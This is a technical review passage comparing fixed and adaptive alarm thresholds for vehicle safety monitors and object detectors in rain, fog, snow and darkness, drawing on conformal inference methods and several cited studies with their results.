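Combined conditions such as rain at night are another difficulty, because if each recording belongs to exactly one group, every combination needs its own group with enough data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups, so a recording can count towards both rain and night. It also allows uncertain membership, such as a 70% chance that it is raining. The guarantee then covers rain as a whole and night as a whole, but engineers who want a guarantee for rain at night still need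 a separate group for it.

Learned limits may also have to change with the car's software. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) measures the weather conditions in which an object detector stops meeting its requirements. Judging one detector by another's limit can reverse the decision about whether the weather is acceptable, even on the same images. Four extra measurements in the local scene reduced both missed violations of the requirements and false alarms on average. Adjusting a learned limit to a new place may therefore not take much data. The paper leaves open whether the limits hold for natural weather on a new route.

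### Thresholds that follow the map, the weather and the clock

An early monitor of this kind was RACCON, which Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2021) describe in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*. It protects a car that is following close behind another. The following car adjusts its speed using the acceleration that the leading car broadcasts by radio, so an attacker who falsifies these messages could cause a crash. RACCON uses a neural network to predict how the following car's controller would normally respond, and raises an alarm if the actual response differs from the prediction by more than the threshold.

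Boddupalli and colleagues recorded about 15 minutes of simulated driving in each of 24 environments, which combined three types of road, four kinds of weather, and day or night. They found that one network could work in all the environments, but the best threshold varied between them. The car therefore downloads a list of thresholds and chooses one based on its map, the weather and the time of day.

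In 15 of the 24 environments, the shared network had a smaller average error than a network trained for that environment alone. Boddupalli and colleagues consider the differences in the other nine insignificant, but in suburban snow by day the shared network's error was nearly four times as large. Larger errors in a healthy car are a reason to set a separate threshold for that environment.

Six thresholds were compared for a windy highway in daytime. The last column gives the smallest constant error in the broadcast acceleration that the monitor could detect during a continuous attack.

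| Threshold | False alarms (share of normal messages) | Smallest error detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 3.0% | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 10.7% | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 11.9% | 0.01 |
| 0.13 | 21.2% | 0 |
| 0.12 | 58.1% | 0 |

Boddupalli and colleagues estimate that a continuous error above 0.04 noticeably affects the car's safety or efficiency. They chose 0.15, the highest of these thresholds that detects such errors. At 100 messages a second, the rate of their recordings, this threshold would raise about 12 false alarms a second. Here an alarm only makes the car recalculate its acceleration from its own sensors, but warning sounds at that rate would be unbearable. They did not test the list of thresholds against a single shared one, so their results show that the best threshold varies but not how much the car gains by switching.

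Data can also supply the numbers in rules that people have written. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) does this for a device that measures blood sugar and gives insulin. Experts describe an unsafe situation in a logical formula, and an algorithm then adjusts the formula to each patient using real or simulated faults. For example, a rule might forbid increasing the insulin dose when blood sugar is falling and already below a level learned for that patient.

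The monitor's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are true, was up to 1.4 times that of the monitors it was compared with. Both misses and false alarms fell, and the system used the monitor's warnings to prevent 54% of the hazards. A similar rule for a car might raise an alarm if the gap ahead is shrinking, the car isn't braking and the time to collision is below a limit learned for each type of road. People can read such a rule much more easily than a neural network. But the success with patients doesn't show that rules learned for one kind of weather would work well in cars, and learning them would require examples of faults in that weather.

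### Adaptive conformal inference

A list of thresholds can't cover conditions that nobody has recorded. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that adjusts during use without information about what has changed. It applies to any software that predicts something it can soon check, such as the gap to the car ahead half a second from now.

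The software puts a margin around each prediction and counts an error when the measured value falls outside it. If the target is 10% errors, the margin starts at the 90th percentile of past prediction errors, so that it would have been too small for 10% of them. The method calls this share α and updates it after each measurement:

next α = α + γ × (target − error)

Here *error* is 1 if the measured value fell outside the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and α at 0.1, the two possible updates are:

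- after an error, α = 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, so the margin widens to the 94.5th percentile;
- after no error, α = 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.105, so the margin narrows slightly, to the 89.5th percentile.

One error lowers α by 0.045, and nine correct predictions together raise it by the same amount. The margin therefore settles only when one prediction in ten is an error. If rain makes the predictions worse, errors become more frequent and the margin widens until the error rate returns to one in ten.

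Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. If the target is 0.1 and α starts at 0.1, the error rate after *T* predictions differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*), where γ is the step size. A step size of 0.05 guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target after 1,900 predictions, or just over three minutes at ten predictions a second. With a step size of 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, it takes 18,100 predictions, or half an hour. A rain shower may be over by then, although the error rate usually gets close to the target sooner than the bound guarantees.

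A large step size makes the margin unstable. With γ at 0.05, three errors in a row reduce α from 0.1 to −0.035. No percentile lies above the 100th, so the method makes the margin infinite until α is no longer negative, which takes seven more predictions. During that time, a collision monitor would sound its alarm continuously, even on an empty road. With γ at 0.005, α would become negative only after 23 errors in a row.

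*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains that the step size should match how much conditions vary, and that much of the original theory rests on unrealistic assumptions, such as comparing new scores with a fixed set of old ones. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods for choosing the step size.

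Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share-price volatility, where it kept the error rate near 10% through the 2008 financial crisis while a fixed margin did not. Share prices suit the method well because the true value is always known the next day, but in a car it is often unavailable.

### A collision monitor that adapts while driving

Lin and colleagues used adaptive conformal inference in a collision monitor for two simulated cars. A neural network predicts a car's path over the next five time steps from its last five positions, speeds and headings. The monitor then computes the *predicted clearance*, which is the shortest distance to any obstacle along that path minus a required safety distance. Five steps later, it can measure the actual clearance and record how much too high the prediction was.

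The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted clearance is below a margin *C*, which is a percentile of its past overestimates of clearance. If the 90th percentile is 0.15 metres and the monitor predicts a clearance of 0.2 metres, it raises no alarm. If the predictions get worse and the percentile rises to 0.25 metres, the same predicted clearance triggers an alarm. Lin and colleagues used a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005.

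A wide margin causes many false alarms, so the method also uses *incremental learning* to improve the predictions. The monitor saves the movements it predicted badly, and further training on these produces additional prediction networks. During the drive, the monitor uses the network whose training data best match the car's recent movement. It keeps the original network for familiar stretches, because a single retrained network improved at the corners but got worse on the straights.

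One of the cars was a one-tenth-scale model that drove around a square of corridors using 21 lidar beams. The researchers removed some beams or added noise to the measured distances. The other was a race car trained with one other car on the track and tested with up to five. The table compares a fixed margin from ordinary conformal prediction with the adaptive margin. Each entry gives the detection rate, followed by the share of alarms that were true.

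| Test | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, undisturbed | 66%, 68% | 90%, 56% | not applicable |
| Model car, five beams missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Model car, strongest noise | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, one other car | 96%, 74% | 96%, 75% | not applicable |
| Race car, up to five others | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

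The adaptive margin alone mostly traded missed faults for false alarms. With strong noise, it raised the detection rate by 6 percentage points but also raised the share of false alarms among all alarms from 21% to 39%. Adding incremental learning removed the extra false alarms and raised detection slightly further. With five missing beams, the adaptive margin did not improve detection, while incremental learning raised it from 56% to 94%.

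Much of the benefit therefore came from better predictions. Lin and colleagues also tried incremental learning with the fixed margin. Under strong noise, it raised the share of predictions for which that margin was wide enough from 72% to 87%, against a target of 90%. With five other cars on the track, the share rose from 64% to 83%. The adaptive margin was still needed to reach the target, and the full method had the highest detection rates, but a fixed margin with a retrained network came much closer to the full method than the table suggests. The race car's fixed margin also had a weak basis, because it came from one moment in each of about ten recorded drives and so was probably just the largest of about ten errors.

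The test with five missing beams shows a weakness in the guarantee. The fixed margin was wide enough for 88% of all predictions, almost exactly as intended, yet the monitor missed 44% of the violations of the safety distance. The target applies to all moments, and most of them are safe, so a monitor can be right 90% of the time and still make most of its errors at the sharp corners where the car is about to hit a wall.

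Incremental learning also worked less well in this test, reducing the share of true alarms from 92% to 76%. The monitor saves only errors above a certain limit for retraining, and when beams were missing, many errors stayed just below it. The new networks therefore had less data to learn from, their predictions remained worse than normal, and the adaptive margin had to stay wide.

None of the tests involved weather, and the monitor had the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. The missing beams and the noise affected only the software that steered the model car. Real rain would also affect the monitor's measurements, including the ones it uses to check its predictions.

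### Retraining a monitor on its own false alarms

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella retrained the autoencoder of SelfOracle, which scores how unfamiliar a camera image looks. They traced many of its false alarms on sunny days to scenes that were rare in the training data. The autoencoder reconstructed these scenes poorly, although the car drove through them without trouble.

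Their method looks for images that score high while the car is driving well. It judges the driving by either the car's distance from the centre of the road, which must stay below 0.5 or 1.5 metres depending on the track, or the steering network's uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, the software runs the network 128 times on the same image, each time with randomly chosen parts switched off, and compares the steering angles. A high score is probably a false alarm if the car is near the centre or the steering angles agree.

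The autoencoder then trains again, with more weight on the images it rebuilt worst. This requires no human labels, because an autoencoder learns by comparing its output with the original image. An earlier version of the method copied the badly rebuilt images and discarded some of the others. It reduced false alarms less, and it did more to worsen the reconstructions of images the autoencoder had already rebuilt well.

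In the configuration that Stocco and Tonella recommend, which uses the steering network's uncertainty, the results averaged over three simulated tracks were:

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per sunny test drive (frames) | 149 | 11 |
| Detection rate in rain, three seconds before a failure | 73% | 91% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 70% | 90% |

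Assuming a drive has about 2,500 frames, as in the paper's examples, the false-alarm rate fell from about 6% of frames to 0.4%. Selecting images by the car's distance from the centre reduced false alarms further, to 3 frames, with the same detection rate.

Although the full method calculates a new threshold after each retraining, Stocco and Tonella ran these tests with the old one, so the improvement came entirely from a better score. The fall in false alarms is unsurprising, because the autoencoder was retrained on the scenes that had caused them and then tested on the same tracks. The higher detection rate is more surprising, since training on more sunny images should not by itself raise the scores of rainy images.

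The study also didn't test adaptation to rain. It retrained the autoencoder on sunny drives and used rain only to cause failures. It also counted false alarms only on sunny drives, so the 90% share of true alarms leaves out any false alarms when the car drove safely on wet roads. Stocco and Tonella expect the method to work for other conditions, but they list testing each retrained monitor as a challenge. A carmaker that has driven 3,000 hours to show a low false-alarm rate would have to show it again for the retrained monitor.

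### Misses that leave no trace

Critics object that a car can learn only from errors it detects. After a false alarm, the car can record that nothing happened. After a miss, there may be no record, for example if the pedestrian the software failed to detect stepped back onto the pavement. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about object detectors. Adaptive conformal inference would therefore bring only the rate of recorded errors to its target. If the target was 2% and a car recorded only one in ten of its misses, the true miss rate would settle at 20%.

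Supporters can reply that a monitor doesn't have to learn from accidents. Lin and colleagues' monitor learns from clearances, which it can measure whether or not the car hits anything, so it gets a label for every moment five steps later. Stocco and Tonella's method uses driving quality in a similar way. In the configuration they recommend, the steering network's uncertainty identified 92% of the sunny-day false alarms as false. Comparing driving quality with the monitor's score can also reveal likely misses, when the car strays from the centre of the road while the score stays low. Their method stores images of poor driving for later evaluation but retrains only on the likely false alarms.

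These replies work as long as the later measurement is reliable. If fog hides a pedestrian during both the prediction and the measurement, the monitor records the prediction as correct. Successful alarms can also cause errors. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an alarm did not change how the car drove. On the road, an alarm would make the car brake, so the clearance would turn out larger than predicted and the monitor would record the prediction as too cautious. The monitor could exclude the moments after each alarm, but it would lose the most informative data.

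For faults that leave no trace, engineers still need labelled examples from test drives or simulations. Conformal risk control can use these examples to set a threshold in advance, but the threshold then won't adapt to conditions the engineers didn't foresee.

### Faults that grow slowly

The other main objection is that a threshold that follows recent data can rise along with a slowly growing fault, so that dirt building up on a lens, for example, never sets off an alarm. Stocco and Tonella accept that this could happen with retraining. If the car still drives reasonably well with a dirty lens, their method would add the blurred images to the training data, and the monitor would become less sensitive to similar faults. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, where the monitor caught most failures both before and after retraining, but those experiments were not a strong test because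 they included no slowly growing fault.

A slow fault can raise the alarm threshold when the threshold follows the score itself. In Lin and colleagues' monitor, the margin follows measured prediction errors. If a worn steering joint gradually makes the car's path harder to predict, the margin widens and the alarm sounds earlier. This could cause a growing number of false alarms, but a driver would at least notice them. A slow fault also can't raise thresholds that engineers set for each condition before the car goes on sale, because those thresholds don't follow recent data.

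For a threshold that does follow the score, Stocco and Tonella suggest keeping an archive of older images so that retraining doesn't fit only the most recent ones. Engineers can also cap the threshold. In the earlier example of the dirty lens, a fixed threshold of 0.065 raised the alarm after 27 hours. An adaptive threshold capped at 0.075 would raise it after 37 hours at the latest. Letting the threshold rise in bad weather can therefore delay this alarm by up to ten hours. A higher cap would let the threshold adapt more but increase the maximum delay.

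## Does adapting the threshold catch more faults in bad weather?

Any monitor catches more faults if engineers lower its threshold and accept more false alarms. An adaptive threshold is worth having only if it reduces the combined harm of misses and false alarms. The cost ratio λ puts both on one scale. If a miss is as bad as λ false alarms, then

cost = λ × misses + false alarms

### The threshold with the lowest cost

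Suppose that healthy and faulty scores follow bell curves centred on *m*₀ and *m*₁, both with standard deviation σ, and that a share *p* of all moments is faulty. Raising the threshold slightly above a value *t* removes a few false alarms and adds a few misses. At the best threshold the two changes cancel:

λ × *p* × *f*₁(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × *f*₀(*t*)

Here *f*₁(*t*) and *f*₀(*t*) are the heights of the faulty and healthy curves at *t*. For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of *f*₁(*t*)/*f*₀(*t*) is (*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*t* − (*m*₀ + *m*₁)/2)/σ², so solving for *t* gives

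*t* = (*m*₀ + *m*₁)/2 + σ²/(*m*₁ − *m*₀) × ln((1 − *p*)/(λ*p*))

The first term is the midpoint between the two centres. The second term raises the threshold when faults are rare and lowers it when missed faults are very harmful. The second term has more influence when the centres are close together, because the score is then less informative.

This example uses λ = 100 and σ = 1. On a dry road, where healthy readings are centred at 0, faulty readings are centred at 3, and faults occur in 0.1% of moments, the best threshold is 1.5 + ln(9.99)/3, or 2.27. If rain raises the healthy centre to 1 and faults stay as rare, the best threshold rises to 2 + ln(9.99)/2, or 3.15. But rain also causes faults, and if they become ten times as common, the best threshold is 2 + ln(0.99)/2, or 2.0, which is lower than on the dry road.

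The table compares three thresholds in this rain. A threshold of 3.27 keeps the false-alarm rate at 1.2% of fault-free moments, the same as on dry roads.

| Faults in rain | Threshold | Misses per 100,000 moments | False alarms per 100,000 moments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of moments | 2.27 (unchanged) | 23 | 10,240 | 12,560 |
| 0.1% of moments | 3.27 (same false-alarm rate) | 61 | 1,170 | 7,220 |
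| 0.1% of moments | 3.15 (lowest cost) | 56 | 1,570 | 7,170 |
| 1% of moments | 2.27 (unchanged) | 232 | 10,150 | 33,340 |
| 1% of moments | 3.27 (same false-alarm rate) | 605 | 1,160 | 61,690 |
| 1% of moments | 2.0 (lowest cost) | 157 | 15,830 | 31,570 |

If faults stay rare in rain, holding the false-alarm rate constant is almost ideal, while leaving the threshold unchanged costs more than the 10,000 it would cost to switch the monitor off. If faults become ten times as common, the unchanged threshold costs only 6% more than the best one, and holding the false-alarm rate constant costs nearly twice as much. The dry-road threshold is the best choice if rain makes faults about six times as common. So an engineer who knows only how rain changes the healthy scores can't tell whether to raise the threshold, lower it or leave it alone.

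Holding the false-alarm rate constant, as many adaptive methods aim to do, therefore does not necessarily minimise harm. A car on the road can't tell true alarms from false ones, so in practice these methods, like adaptive conformal inference, keep adjusting the threshold until the share of moments with any alarm, true or false, settles at the target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) describes the guarantee of reaching that target as a matter of accounting, which holds whatever the monitor encounters.

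A rise in real faults also pushes the threshold up, because true alarms count toward the total alarm rate. On the example's dry road, true and false alarms together sound in 1.24% of moments. A method that kept this rate in rain with frequent faults would settle at a threshold of about 3.37 and miss 64% of the faults.

Whether or not the scores follow bell curves, the best threshold is the score at which the probability of a fault is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% for λ = 100. That probability is the same in all weather, but the score that corresponds to it can change, though perhaps very little.

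### A limit on missed objects in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues studied an object detector rather than a safety monitor. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and reports those that score above a threshold. A miss is a real object that the detector doesn't report, and a false alarm is a reported object that doesn't exist. The trade-off between misses and false alarms is the same as for a monitor.

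They took an existing detector, YOLOv8x, and changed only the threshold. They tested it on DAWN, about 1,000 real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, and on BDD100K, a much larger collection of driving images, many taken at night. They used conformal risk control to set thresholds at which the detector should miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image.

| Images | Threshold | Missed objects | False detections per image |
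|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separate | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Set on clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separate | within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

Taylor and colleagues split the images into calibration and test halves in 200 random ways, and the shared threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of them, so its failure there did not come from one unlucky split. Separate thresholds therefore work better in fog and darkness if the only aim is to find more objects.

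At night, the adapted threshold produces 117 false detections per image. At ten frames a second, that would be 1,170 a second, although tracking software would discard many that don't persist. BDD100K has about 11 labelled vehicles and people per night-time city image, based on the label counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026). Reducing the misses from 36% to 20% would therefore recover about two objects per image while adding somewhat fewer than 117 false ones, because the clear-day threshold already produced some.

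Even with the threshold at 0.001, almost zero, YOLOv8x failed to find 11% to 18% of the objects.

### One cost ratio for all weather

Taylor and colleagues propose choosing λ instead of a budget for misses, because such a budget lets the number of false detections grow without limit. They first found the single threshold that minimised the cost on 21,831 training images, then tried separate thresholds for each kind of weather. Adapting to the weather brought essentially no gain, as the cost with separate thresholds was 0.98 to 1.03 times the cost with the single one.

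This result is consistent with the failure of the clear-day threshold at night. Suppose a detection with a score of 0.2 has a 10% chance of being real both by day and at night. For λ = 9, the best threshold is then 0.2 in both cases, since 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. The detector misses more objects at night because more of them score below 0.2, but detections just below the threshold are still too unlikely to be real to be worth reporting. Meeting the miss budget requires reporting them anyway. A separate threshold reduces the weighted total of misses and false alarms only if the weather changes the chance that a detection with a given score is real.

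Taylor and colleagues found that judging each detection separately helped more. If a detection has a probability *q* of being real, reporting it adds an expected penalty of 1 − *q*, measured in false alarms, and leaving it out adds λ*q*. The detector should therefore report it when *q* is at least 1/(1 + λ). For a detection with a 10% chance of being real, the expected penalty for reporting it is 0.9. The penalty for leaving it out is 3 when λ = 30, so the detector should report it, but only 0.3 when λ = 3, so it should not.

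They estimate *q* with a set of decision trees. The inputs are the score, the size and position of the detection, its overlap with stronger detections, and 48 internal values from the detector. The trees need no weather label. Adding the internal values reduced the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and 0.5% on DAWN, compared with trees that used only the other inputs. Every attempt to pick a threshold for each image failed the tests they had set in advance. An ideal threshold for each image, chosen with hindsight, would have done better, but 87% to 91% of its advantage on BDD100K was due to chance.

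Weather also affects the probabilities. In the DAWN fog images, 17% of the detections given a probability of about 9.1% were real. With λ = 10, the rule's cutoff is 9.1%, so it would discard some detections in fog that are worth keeping.

Much of the evaluation is still only planned. The main test will compare the cost of the per-detection rule with that of a single threshold on both sets of images, for λ between 1 and 100. Taylor and colleagues also plan to correct the probabilities separately for each condition, try smaller detectors, and combine λ with a miss budget so that the detector uses whichever is more cautious. The published figures give stronger support to the claim that weather-specific thresholds gain little at a fixed λ than to the proposed replacement.

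### The same detector with fixed and adaptive thresholds

Becker and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive thresholds. They used a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, to find people in 1,650 everyday photographs. They tested each photograph in its original form and with each of 17 artificial disturbances at three strengths, a total of 85,800 images. The disturbances included fog, snow, frost, splashes on the lens, blur and noise.

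The adaptive version uses a second, smaller network that takes the detector's internal signals for one image as input and predicts how the detection rate and the number of false detections would change with the threshold. It then picks the threshold with the highest predicted F1 score.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False detections per image | F1, all images together | F1, average over conditions |
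|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set on undisturbed images | 51.2% | 0.148 | 0.6494 | 0.6407 |
| Fixed, set for the mix of conditions | 55.6% | 0.285 | 0.6617 | 0.6536 |
| Adaptive | 56.6% | 0.327 | 0.6622 | 0.6604 |
| Best for each condition, with hindsight | 56.5% | 0.324 | 0.6625 | 0.6620 |

The adaptive threshold found more people than the threshold set on undisturbed images, but it more than doubled the false detections. Adapting lowered the threshold, which added about 1.4 false detections for each additional person found. It did not reduce false detections in any of the 18 conditions.

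About four-fifths of the increase in detection came from choosing a better fixed threshold. Across all images, the adaptive threshold improved F1 by only 0.0005 compared with the better fixed threshold, which is within the statistical uncertainty. But it performed more consistently, because it did better in the conditions that differed most from the average.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score also means treating a miss as λ times as bad as a false detection. By a formula in Taylor and colleagues' paper, λ = 2/F1 − 1, which is about 2 here. An engineer who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false detection would set all of these thresholds much lower, which might change the result of the comparison.

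A second test limited false detections to 0.1 per image in every condition. A fixed threshold, which has to be strict enough for the worst condition, found 43.8% of people on average. The adaptive threshold found 46.2%, and thresholds chosen with full knowledge of the condition found 48.6%. All three had the same limit, so the adaptive threshold's gain did not come from allowing more false detections. However, it needed a safety margin tuned on labelled images from the same conditions. Without that margin, it exceeded the limit in about ten of the 18 conditions.

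In the artificial weather, the adaptive threshold gained little, and in fog it lost slightly.

| Disturbance | F1, fixed threshold for undisturbed images | F1, adaptive | F1, best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Fog | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| Frost | 0.721 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Snow | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
| Splashes | 0.704 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| Blur, as if through rough glass | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.586 |

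Snow reduced F1 by 0.20, and even the best threshold recovered only 0.011 of that. Snow mostly made people harder to distinguish from the background, which no threshold can correct. In fog, the best threshold was 0.277, almost the same as the 0.272 for undisturbed images, so there was little need to adapt it. The adaptive version still lowered the threshold to 0.220 on average and did slightly worse than the fixed one. Strong blur and coarse pixels changed the best threshold far more, so an adaptive threshold may be more useful for a blurred lens than for bad weather.

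### Real rain, snow and darkness

Because artificial fog on a holiday photograph may not resemble fog on a road, Becker and colleagues also ran the detector on BDD100K, this time to find cars, trucks and buses. They set a separate threshold for each condition, using the weather and time of day recorded with each image, and compared each one with the threshold for clear days.

| Condition | Change in F1, all vehicles | Change in F1, large vehicles in the image |
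|---|---|---|
| Rain, day | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Snow, day | −0.003 | +0.005 |
| Clear, night | +0.014 | +0.032 |
| Rain, night | −0.001 | +0.025 |
| Snow, night | +0.005 | +0.018 |

In daytime rain and snow, the detector behaved almost as it did on clear days. The differences were about as large as those between two random samples of the same condition, so there was little for a separate threshold to correct. Darkness changed the detector's behaviour about four times as much. The gains at night were larger for vehicles that take up more of the image, which are mostly the nearby ones that matter most for braking. A night-time threshold for close vehicles is therefore the best-supported use of adaptation in these data, though a gain of 0.03 is modest.

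Fog remains almost untested because the part of BDD100K used for testing has only 13 foggy images. A separate threshold raised F1 for large vehicles in those images by 0.11, but there are too few images to establish that it helps. The other results are also somewhat optimistic for a real car, because they rely on weather labels and a car would have to detect the weather.

A carmaker would have to repeat such measurements for each new version of its detector. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* suggests that this need not take long if the test conditions are well chosen. In one run, its method measured the RT-DETR-L detector in 67 of 729 combinations of fog, low light and snow on the ground, and predicted whether the detector would meet its requirements in the rest. The method wrongly passed the detector in six of the 544 combinations where it failed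 the requirements, and wrongly failed it in three of the 185 where it met them.

In a master's thesis, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo (2025) measured how far away a detector could recognise a red car in simulated rain, fog, wet roads and darkness, using two fixed confidence thresholds, 0.50 and 0.25. The results give an idea of how much a threshold matters compared with a better detector.

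| Detector | Average distance at 0.50 | Average distance at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 36 m | 42 m |
| Trained on simulated bad weather, tested in new towns | 51 m | 54 m |
| Trained on simulated bad weather, tested in the same towns | 60 m | 65 m |

Halving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 in all conditions added 3 to 6 metres of warning. At 25 metres a second, 5 metres is a fifth of a second. The lower threshold also raised the false-positive rate, to 3.8% for the detector in new towns. Training on bad weather added 12 to 24 metres, though part of that gain probably came from training on simulator images, which the detector trained on photographs did not have. Guo did not test a threshold that changed with the weather, but the gain from halving it gives a rough idea of what such a threshold could add, which is much less than the training added.

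### When the faulty scores stay far away

Adaptation works much better when disturbances shift the healthy scores but leave the faults easy to see. *Distributed H−/H∞ Attack Detection for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Platoons* gives an example with simulated cars that follow each other closely and share data by radio. Each car computes a residual to detect false data from an attacker. The static threshold comes from drives without attacks. The adaptive threshold is 40 times the car's recent average residual energy. It stays frozen during an alarm and for three seconds afterwards so that an ongoing attack cannot raise it.

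With disturbances 1.5 times as strong as in calibration, the static threshold gave false alarms on 0.76% of samples and the adaptive one on 0.81%. With disturbances twice as strong, the rates were 16.4% for the static threshold and 2.1% for the adaptive one. The detection rate during attacks fell only from 100% to 99.9%.

That gain has almost no downside because the attacks were large. They changed the reported speeds by 1.5 to 3.5 metres a second, so even a much higher threshold caught them. A subtler attack of at most 0.03 metres a second never set off the static alarm, even with normal disturbances, and a higher threshold would not catch it either. Freezing also does not help with a fault that grows too slowly to start an alarm.

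Reducing false alarms matters for safety here because an alarm makes the car follow less tightly. In a separate test, an attack caused an average peak spacing error of 10.8 metres without a detector and 7.9 metres with one. When the researchers added random false alarms on 5% of samples, the error grew to 13.8 metres, worse than having no detector.

The disturbances in this simulation were not weather, and they resemble it only if rain or wind makes the residual larger without hiding the attack. For a camera in fog, the snow and fog results of Becker and colleagues are probably a better guide.

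### Highway cameras and city buses

Two comparisons from outside the vehicle show that the effect of adapting a threshold depends heavily on which variable it follows. *Lane-Wise Highway Anomaly Detection* (Qiu, Reindl and colleagues, 2025) used fixed roadside cameras in Indiana to count the vehicles in each lane. An autoencoder scored how unusual each 15-minute pattern was, and the system looked for blocked lanes, objects on the road, congestion and cameras that had moved. One version used a single threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, and the other used a separate 99th percentile for night, morning, afternoon and evening.

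The time-dependent threshold reduced misses from 23% to 9.3% and false alarms from 6% to 0.6% of normal samples. Traffic at 3 a.m. is very different from traffic at noon, so a pattern that is normal at one hour can be a clear warning at another. The system also gets the hour from a clock, so fog doesn't affect that input.

The percentages correspond to small counts. The single threshold missed about 10 of 43 anomalies and gave about 20 false alarms on 341 normal samples, while the time-dependent version missed about 4 and gave about 2. Two inconsistencies also make the size of the gain uncertain. A single 99th-percentile threshold should give false alarms on about 1% of normal samples that resemble the training data, and it is unclear why it gave them on 6%. Qiu and colleagues also list an accuracy of 54% for the time-dependent version, but its low error rates imply about 98%.

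In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, Germano and Campelo (2026) scored about 22,600 bus trips in a Brazilian city by how unusual their GPS traces were. They then tried four ways of setting the alarm threshold for the same scores. On 22 March the buses' position data were badly degraded, with only about an eighth as many records as on other Sundays, so a good rule should have flagged many more trips than usual.

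| Rule | Trips flagged overall | Trips flagged on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at the 95th percentile | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Moving threshold, recalculated for each day from the other days | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Scores rescaled for each hour of the day | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Scores rescaled for each bus line | 6.1% | 29.3% |

Some bus lines always had high scores, so most alarms from a shared threshold came from those lines, whatever the day. Rescaling the scores by line removed that difference and helped far more than moving the threshold or rescaling by hour. Rescaling by hour worked well for highway traffic but badly for buses. Carmakers could also find that differences between cameras or types of road matter more than the weather, and they can check this in recorded drives before building a weather-dependent threshold.

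Germano and Campelo's test shows only that the alarm responded to bad position data. They did not measure misses or false alarms in the usual sense, and they have no confirmed case in which the alarm detected a real disruption of the bus service.

In their study, the autoencoder first took hourly rainfall as an input, and it flagged 12.2% of trips in rainy hours against 4.4% in dry ones. When they retrained it without rainfall, it flagged 5.4% and 5.0%. The first version flagged more trips in rainy hours because it was bad at reconstructing a rare input value. The rain itself had barely changed how the buses moved. Giving a car's monitor a rain reading could cause false alarms in the same way, unless the training data include plenty of rain.

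### Benefits claimed without a comparison

Several papers recommend thresholds that adapt to driving conditions but don't test them against a fixed one. Shit and Subudhi (2025), in *AI-Powered Anomaly Detection with Blockchain for Real-Time Security and Reliability*, describe a monitor for sensor failures and cyberattacks whose threshold depends on speed, weather and whether the car is in a city or on a highway. They write that adapting the threshold significantly reduces false positives in challenging conditions. Their experiment simulated 50 cars and ran 100 tests of each of four kinds of attack or failure. For falsified GPS signals, the monitor caught 92.3% of cases, and 94.7% of its alarms were true. But the paper doesn't include a run with a fixed threshold or separate results for rain and clear weather, so we can't tell whether adapting the threshold helped.

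*Research on recognition of slippery road surface and collision warning system* tests a warning system that extends its danger zone on slippery roads. At 40 km/h the zone is 25.6 metres long on a dry road, 33.6 metres on a wet one and 49.6 metres on snow. The warning for a stationary obstacle comes 24 metres, or about 2.2 seconds, earlier on snow than on a dry road. The stopping-distance formula supports using a longer zone on slippery roads, but these lengths show only that the system adjusts its threshold as designed. To count the collisions it prevents and the needless warnings it adds, researchers would need to test both the long zone and the dry-road zone in drives on snow.

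At least one comparison exists for thresholds that adapt to speed. In *Research on the Influence of Vehicle Speed on Safety Warning Algorithm*, a lane-change warning with speed-dependent thresholds was on average 5.3% more accurate than one alternative and 13% more accurate than the rules in the standard ISO 17387. According to the paper, the new thresholds solved the problem of frequent false alarms. Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so the result may not hold for a driver who minds one much more than the other. It also may not carry over to weather, because a car measures its own speed far more reliably than it can judge fog or ice.

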